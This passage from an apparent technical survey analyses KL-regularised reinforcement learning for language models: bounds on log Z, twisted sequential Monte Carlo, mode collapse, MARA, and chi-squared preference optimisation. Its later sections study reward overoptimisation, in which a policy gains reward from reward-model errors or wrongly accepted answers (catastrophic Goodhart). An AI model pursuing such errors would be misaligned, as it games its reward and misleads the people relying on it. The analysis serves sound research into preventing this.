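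To measure the distance properly, we need an estimate of log Z whose bias has a known direction. We draw K responses from any convenient distribution, called the proposal, and weight each by reference × exp(r/beta)/proposal. The expected weight is Z(x), but the log of the sample mean is too low on average, as in the Kimi K1.5 regression, so its expected value is a lower bound on log Z. When K = 1 and the proposal is the policy, this bound is J/beta.

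An upper bound requires replacing one of the K draws with an exact sample from the target. Because the target gives responses with large weights more probability than the proposal does, the logarithm of the mean weight is now too high on average. With K equal to 1, the excess is the forward KL from the target to the proposal. The table shows both bounds for the three-response example, where the proposal is the reference policy and the true value is 1.027.

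| K | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 1.350 |
| 2 | 0.837 | 1.205 |
| 100 | 1.023 | 1.031 |

Subtracting J/beta from both bounds gives a range for a policy's distance from the target. For the policy that always answers C, the range with K = 2 is 0.446 to 0.814, and the true distance is 0.637.

Long responses need a better method, because a few weights dominate the mean. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, build K responses in parallel:

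1. Add one token to each unfinished response, drawn from the proposal.
2. Weight each response using a learned "twist" function, which estimates the average of exp(r/beta) over the ways in which the reference policy might finish it.
3. Resample, so that promising responses are copied and unpromising ones disappear.
4. Repeat until the responses are complete, using the real reward at the last step.

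The ideal twist is exp(V/beta), where V is the soft value described in the previous section. The product of the mean weights from all the steps estimates Z correctly on average even if the twists are poor, though poor twists make the estimate noisier. The logarithm of this estimate is, on average, a lower bound on log Z. For the upper bound, one of the K particles is an exact target sample that always survives resampling.

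Zhao and colleagues used these bounds to compare PPO, which minimises the reverse KL, with distributional policy gradients, which minimise the forward KL. The tasks were to write toxic stories, write one-star reviews, and fill in 15 missing tokens before a given ending. They used small models, GPT-2 Medium for the reviews and a model trained on simple children's stories for the other two tasks.

| Task | Method | Reverse KL to target | Forward KL from target |
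|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic stories | PPO | 0.98 | 1.32 |
| Toxic stories | Distributional policy gradients | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| One-star reviews | PPO | 1.04 | 0.87 |
| One-star reviews | Distributional policy gradients | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Infilling | PPO | 19.37 | 14.07 |
| Infilling | Distributional policy gradients | 13.27 | 4.90 |

On toxic stories, each method did better on the divergence that it minimises. On infilling, PPO was further from the target than distributional policy gradients on both divergences, including the one PPO minimises. Distributional policy gradients had the advantage of training on exact target samples in that task, but neither method came close to the target. With J alone, we could have ranked the two methods correctly on reverse KL, but we could not have seen that both were so far from the target.

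### Why exact target samples are scarce

The researchers chose these tasks partly because exact samples were available. For infilling, generating 25 tokens from the original model and treating the last ten as the given ending makes the first 15 an exact sample from the target for that ending. For the toxic stories and the reviews, the researchers could get exact samples by filtering the original model's output.

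Filtering becomes expensive quickly. The filter described earlier, which keeps a response with probability exp((r − r_max)/beta), needs C draws on average for each response it keeps, where

C = the largest value of target(y | x)/reference(y | x)

if some response attains the maximum reward. In the three-response example C is 2.65. But the logarithm of C is at least KL(target || reference), so a target with a divergence of 25, about as far as the RLHF policies in *Beyond RLHF* moved, would require at least 70 billion draws.

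A better algorithm can't always avoid needing this many samples. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) prove that algorithms that learn by sampling from a language model need, in the worst case, a number of samples at least proportional to C to find a nearly optimal policy, even when few reward labels would be enough. Their proof uses a simple class of policies, and real tasks may have structure that makes them easier. Learned twists exploit such structure. In a stricter version of the toxic-story task, an exact sample could take hundreds of thousands of draws, and importance sampling from the original model generally found no qualifying story. Sampling with learned twists gave tight bounds from far fewer responses.

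Without an exact sample from the target, only the lower bound is available, and it can prove that a policy is far from its target but not that it is close.

### Plots of reward against KL

Most papers instead plot each policy's expected reward (vertical axis) against its KL divergence from the reference policy (horizontal axis). Policies with the same J lie on a straight line with slope beta. The target lies on the highest such line that any policy can reach, and each policy's point is a vertical distance of beta × KL(policy || target) below that line.

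In the three-response example with beta equal to 1, this line starts at a reward of 1.027 and has a slope of 1. The policy that gives each response a third of the probability has a KL of 0.070 and a reward of 1.000. The line's height at that KL is 1.097, so the policy is 0.097 below it, and this gap is its distance from the target. As beta varies, the targets trace a curve that no policy can rise above. If we knew that curve, we could use the plot to tell how far a policy is from the target, but a real plot contains only trained policies, and even the best of them may be far below the curve.

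The plot helps compare training methods because it separates those that earn more reward at a given KL from those that only move further from the reference policy. But very different policies can land on the same point of the plot. Suppose every prompt has four correct answers, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 12.5%. One policy gives a single correct answer on half the prompts and uses all four equally on the rest. Another uses two correct answers equally on every prompt. Both have a reward of 1 and an average KL of log 4, although the first has lost all variety on half the prompts.

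Rare failures also have almost no effect on the average reward. If one response in 10,000 scores 10 points below the others, removing it raises the average by only 0.001. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated the problem with two-token continuations of "This man is a", which are short enough to compute the probability of offensive output exactly. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced that probability quickly and then made little further progress, because the policy seldom sampled the offensive outputs. The paper's own method, which trains a second model to find low-reward outputs, reached a much lower probability of offensive output with nearly the same average reward.

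### Is the target itself concentrated?

Training often raises the chance that a single attempt at a problem is correct but lowers the chance that at least one of many attempts is correct, sometimes below the original model's level. The trained policy produces some solutions more often but no longer finds others.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the objective's optimum is often itself mode-collapsed. They start from the pair identity, under which the target's odds of one response over another are the reference policy's odds multiplied by exp(difference in reward/beta).

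If the reference probabilities are equal and beta is 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one response about 10^43 times as likely as the other. If the rewards are equal, the target keeps the reference ratio at every beta, so a correct solution that was 15 times as likely as another remains 15 times as likely. When both differ, only one value of beta can make the two responses equally likely. For A and C in the three-response example, that value is about 2.2. At higher betas the target gives more probability to A, which is common under the reference policy, and at lower betas it gives more to C, which has the higher reward.

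*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) claims the opposite, that KL regularisation prevents collapse because the optimum gives every response some probability. Every response does get some probability, but this offers little protection against collapse. With beta at 0.1, the target in the three-response example gives A a probability of 5 × 10^−9, which is too low for A to appear in practice.

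A forward KL penalty doesn't prevent this concentration either. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) groups responses into strategies and bounds the total probability of all but the best one by beta(1 − p)/Δ, where p is the best strategy's probability under the reference policy and Δ is its reward advantage over the runner-up. If beta is 0.01, p is 0.2 and Δ is 0.1, the other strategies share at most 8%. Under the usual reverse KL penalty they would share at most 0.02%, so the forward KL slows the concentration considerably.

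The argument by GX-Chen and colleagues is strongest when rewards vary and beta is small. When correct answers all earn the same reward, "collapse" overstates the result, because the target keeps the reference policy's variety among them but adds none. A policy that loses some of those answers does not match the target.

### Or does the policy miss part of its target?

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, blames such departures on the network's limits. With 0/1 rewards and a shrinking beta, the target approaches the reference policy restricted to correct answers, which he shows is the fully correct distribution closest to the reference policy. But if the network can't represent it, a small beta favours whichever available policy makes the fewest mistakes, however narrow it is. His example has three correct answers and two wrong ones:

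| Distribution | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Reference restricted to correct answers | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Varied policy | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Narrow policy | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.02 |

The varied policy is much closer to the restricted reference in total variation, but J is higher for the narrow policy when beta is below about 0.064, because its extra five percentage points of accuracy then outweigh its larger KL penalty. Training on the forward KL from the restricted reference instead would reward covering all three answers.

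A network's limited capacity doesn't explain every failure to reach the target. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. All but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single number. Most collapsed to 1, which was more likely under the original model, but the other collapsed runs must have settled on 2. Because the rewards were equal, every run's target kept the original model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so the runs that settled on 2 missed it. The network was able to mix the two numbers, because many runs with modified rewards output them almost equally often.

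A likelier explanation is that J pulls the policy only weakly toward the target. If the reference policy chose 1 in 70% of its valid answers, always answering 1 would lower J by only 0.36 beta compared with keeping that mixture. With beta at 0.01, the difference is 0.0036, which sampling noise can easily hide. An answer is also hard to recover once it has disappeared. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), a study of image generation, points out that the KL penalty acts only on samples that the policy still produces.

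Other papers emphasise different causes of lost diversity. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) cites Gai and colleagues' finding that KL-regularised training amplifies the reference policy's imbalance among correct answers. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) attributes the loss of entropy to noise that accumulates over long training and degrades the target distribution. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the expected-reward term and treats the KL penalty as an opposing force that needs careful tuning. This last explanation is compatible with a concentrated target, because the target is the distribution at which the reward term and the penalty balance.

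Developers don't need to know Z(x) to test whether the policy has missed its target or the target itself is unsuitable. At the target, equally rewarded responses to the same prompt should all have the same log-ratio between the trained and reference policies. If training has made one correct solution eight times as likely and another a tenth as likely, the policy is not at its target, and changing the target alone may not restore the lost solution. If the log-ratios agree and the answers still lack variety, the lack of variety comes from the target.

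### Changing the reward to spread the target

For the second case, GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It picks a reward threshold and takes the response above it that is most likely under the reference policy as an anchor, z. Every other response above the threshold receives the new reward

r(x, z) + beta [ log reference(z | x) − log reference(y | x) ]

The added term cancels the response's reference probability, so all responses above the threshold have the same target probability. In the three-response example with beta and the threshold both equal to 1, B is the anchor and C's reward falls from 2 to 1.41. The target probabilities of A, B and C become 0.235, 0.383 and 0.383. The target does not distinguish between responses of different quality above the threshold. The method also removes the reference policy's bias towards natural wording there, so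 the reward model has to keep odd strings out, as with the entropy term.

The researchers tested it on open-ended chat with Qwen3-1.7B. They scored the answers with a reward model not used in training and counted how many functionally distinct answers the model gave. RLOO is a policy gradient method with leave-one-out baselines.

| Method | Held-out reward | Distinct answers | Semantic diversity |
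|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the reward and 0.25 for the number of distinct answers, so only the forward-KL version has a reasonably clear advantage over RLOO in variety. By the semantic measure, every trained model was less diverse than the original. In a drug-design task, the method found 4% more high-scoring molecules than the standard algorithm at the lower of two quality thresholds, but not a larger number of distinct structural groups.

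### How the target magnifies reward errors

Let e(x, y) be the fitted reward minus the response's true quality, measured on the same scale. The target is then

target(y | x) = reference(y | x) exp( quality/beta ) exp( e(x, y)/beta ) / Z(x)

Reward errors that average to zero don't cancel in this formula. With beta at 0.25, overrating a response by 1 multiplies its weight by 55 and underrating it by 1 divides its weight by 55, so the overrated responses get almost all the probability.

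Overrated responses can make up much of the target even if they are very rare. Suppose one response in a million is overrated and the rest all have the same correct reward. The overrated ones make up half the target when e/beta is 13.8, which takes an error e of 13.8 if beta is 1, but only 0.69 if beta is 0.05, the coefficient *Beyond RLHF* uses in its summarisation experiment. A policy that stops short of its target may never sample such responses, so incomplete training can protect against a bad reward.

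This fits the usual pattern of overoptimisation. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) reports that a 2023 study led by Leo Gao found that true performance starts to fall if the KL divergence grows too large. Çağatan and Akgün's 2025 entropy runs had the same problem.

If a program checks answers and gives rewards between 0 and 1, the target can raise an answer's probability by at most a factor of exp(1/beta), but it still favours wrong answers that the program accepts. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's answers are correct and the program wrongly accepts another 1% of its answers. As beta approaches zero, the share of the target's answers that are wrong approaches half. Changing beta can't make the correct answers more likely relative to the wrongly accepted ones, because both earn the same reward.

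### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues find that whether a KL penalty can limit the damage from a bad reward depends on how common extreme reward errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. They prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy has both an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

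The proof sets the probability of a reward above a threshold t to c/t, for some constant c, which adds at least about c to the average reward. The table uses c = 10 and compares a standard normal reward with one that exceeds t with probability 1/t³.

| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding t | KL, normal reward | KL, heavy-tailed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 500 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 5,000 | 0.15 |
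| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 5 million | 0.0003 |

If the extreme rewards come from errors, the policy's true quality doesn't improve. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. For a heavy-tailed reward, the normaliser Z(x), which is the average of exp(r/beta), is also infinite at every beta, so J has no upper limit and the usual target doesn't exist. Real rewards are finite because responses have limited length, but a few extreme scores can still account for most of Z(x).

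If quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the target's average quality grows without limit as beta shrinks. For example, if both are normal under the reference policy, with variances of 1 and s², the target raises average quality by 1/beta and average error by s²/beta. Some of the optimisation goes into increasing error, but this never reverses the gain in quality. The decline in the 2023 study must therefore have some other cause, such as errors that depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues concede that independence seems to fail in practice.

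"Catastrophic Goodhart" examines two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's rewards were approximately normal on 16,000 responses written by a chat model, but the evidence for normality was ambiguous on random tokens. The paper also reports a search for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would incur a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. With the same KL divergence, a policy could instead produce only the best 1 in 630,000 of the chat model's responses.

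These results are reassuring about ordinary responses, but 16,000 samples provide little information about events much rarer than one in 16,000. A policy with a KL divergence of 25 can concentrate on responses far rarer than that. Light-tailed rewards can also have heavy-tailed errors, although Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely.

### A chi-squared penalty

The chi-squared divergence limits the effect of errors more directly. As before, let u be the policy's probability of a response divided by the reference policy's, and write chi² for the divergence. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

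average error under the policy − average error under the reference ≤ σ √chi²

where σ is the standard deviation of the error under the reference policy. A policy with a small chi-squared divergence therefore can't gain much reward from errors, even heavy-tailed ones, as long as their variance is finite. In the heavy-tailed example, raising the threshold from 1,000 to 1,000,000 reduces the KL divergence to almost nothing but increases the chi-squared divergence from about 10^5 to 10^8.

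Chi-squared preference optimisation, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies this idea to stored pairs. It keeps DPO's loss but replaces each log u with u + log u:

−log σ( beta [ (u_a + log u_a) − (u_b + log u_b) ] )

The extra term adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty, and the normaliser still cancels. Large values of u now grow roughly in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially. In the earlier case, where e/beta is 13.8, the total probability of the overrated responses rises from one in a million to about 12 in a million, compared with one half under the KL penalty alone.

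The method's guarantee compares the trained policy with any chosen comparison policy. Ignoring constants that depend on the range of rewards, the shortfall in true reward is at most

√( C₂ log(P/δ)/n )

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here n is the number of comparisons, P is the number of candidate policies, and C₂ is 1 plus the comparison policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference policy, which supplies the data. The candidates must include the optimum of the penalised objective. As with the method of Barla and colleagues, the data need to cover only the comparison policy.

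The chi-squared penalty restrains excellent responses as well as overrated ones. An excellent answer that the reference policy gives once in a million attempts would also rise to only about 12 in a million. The penalty therefore suits cases where developers distrust the reward and the reference policy already gives good answers fairly often.
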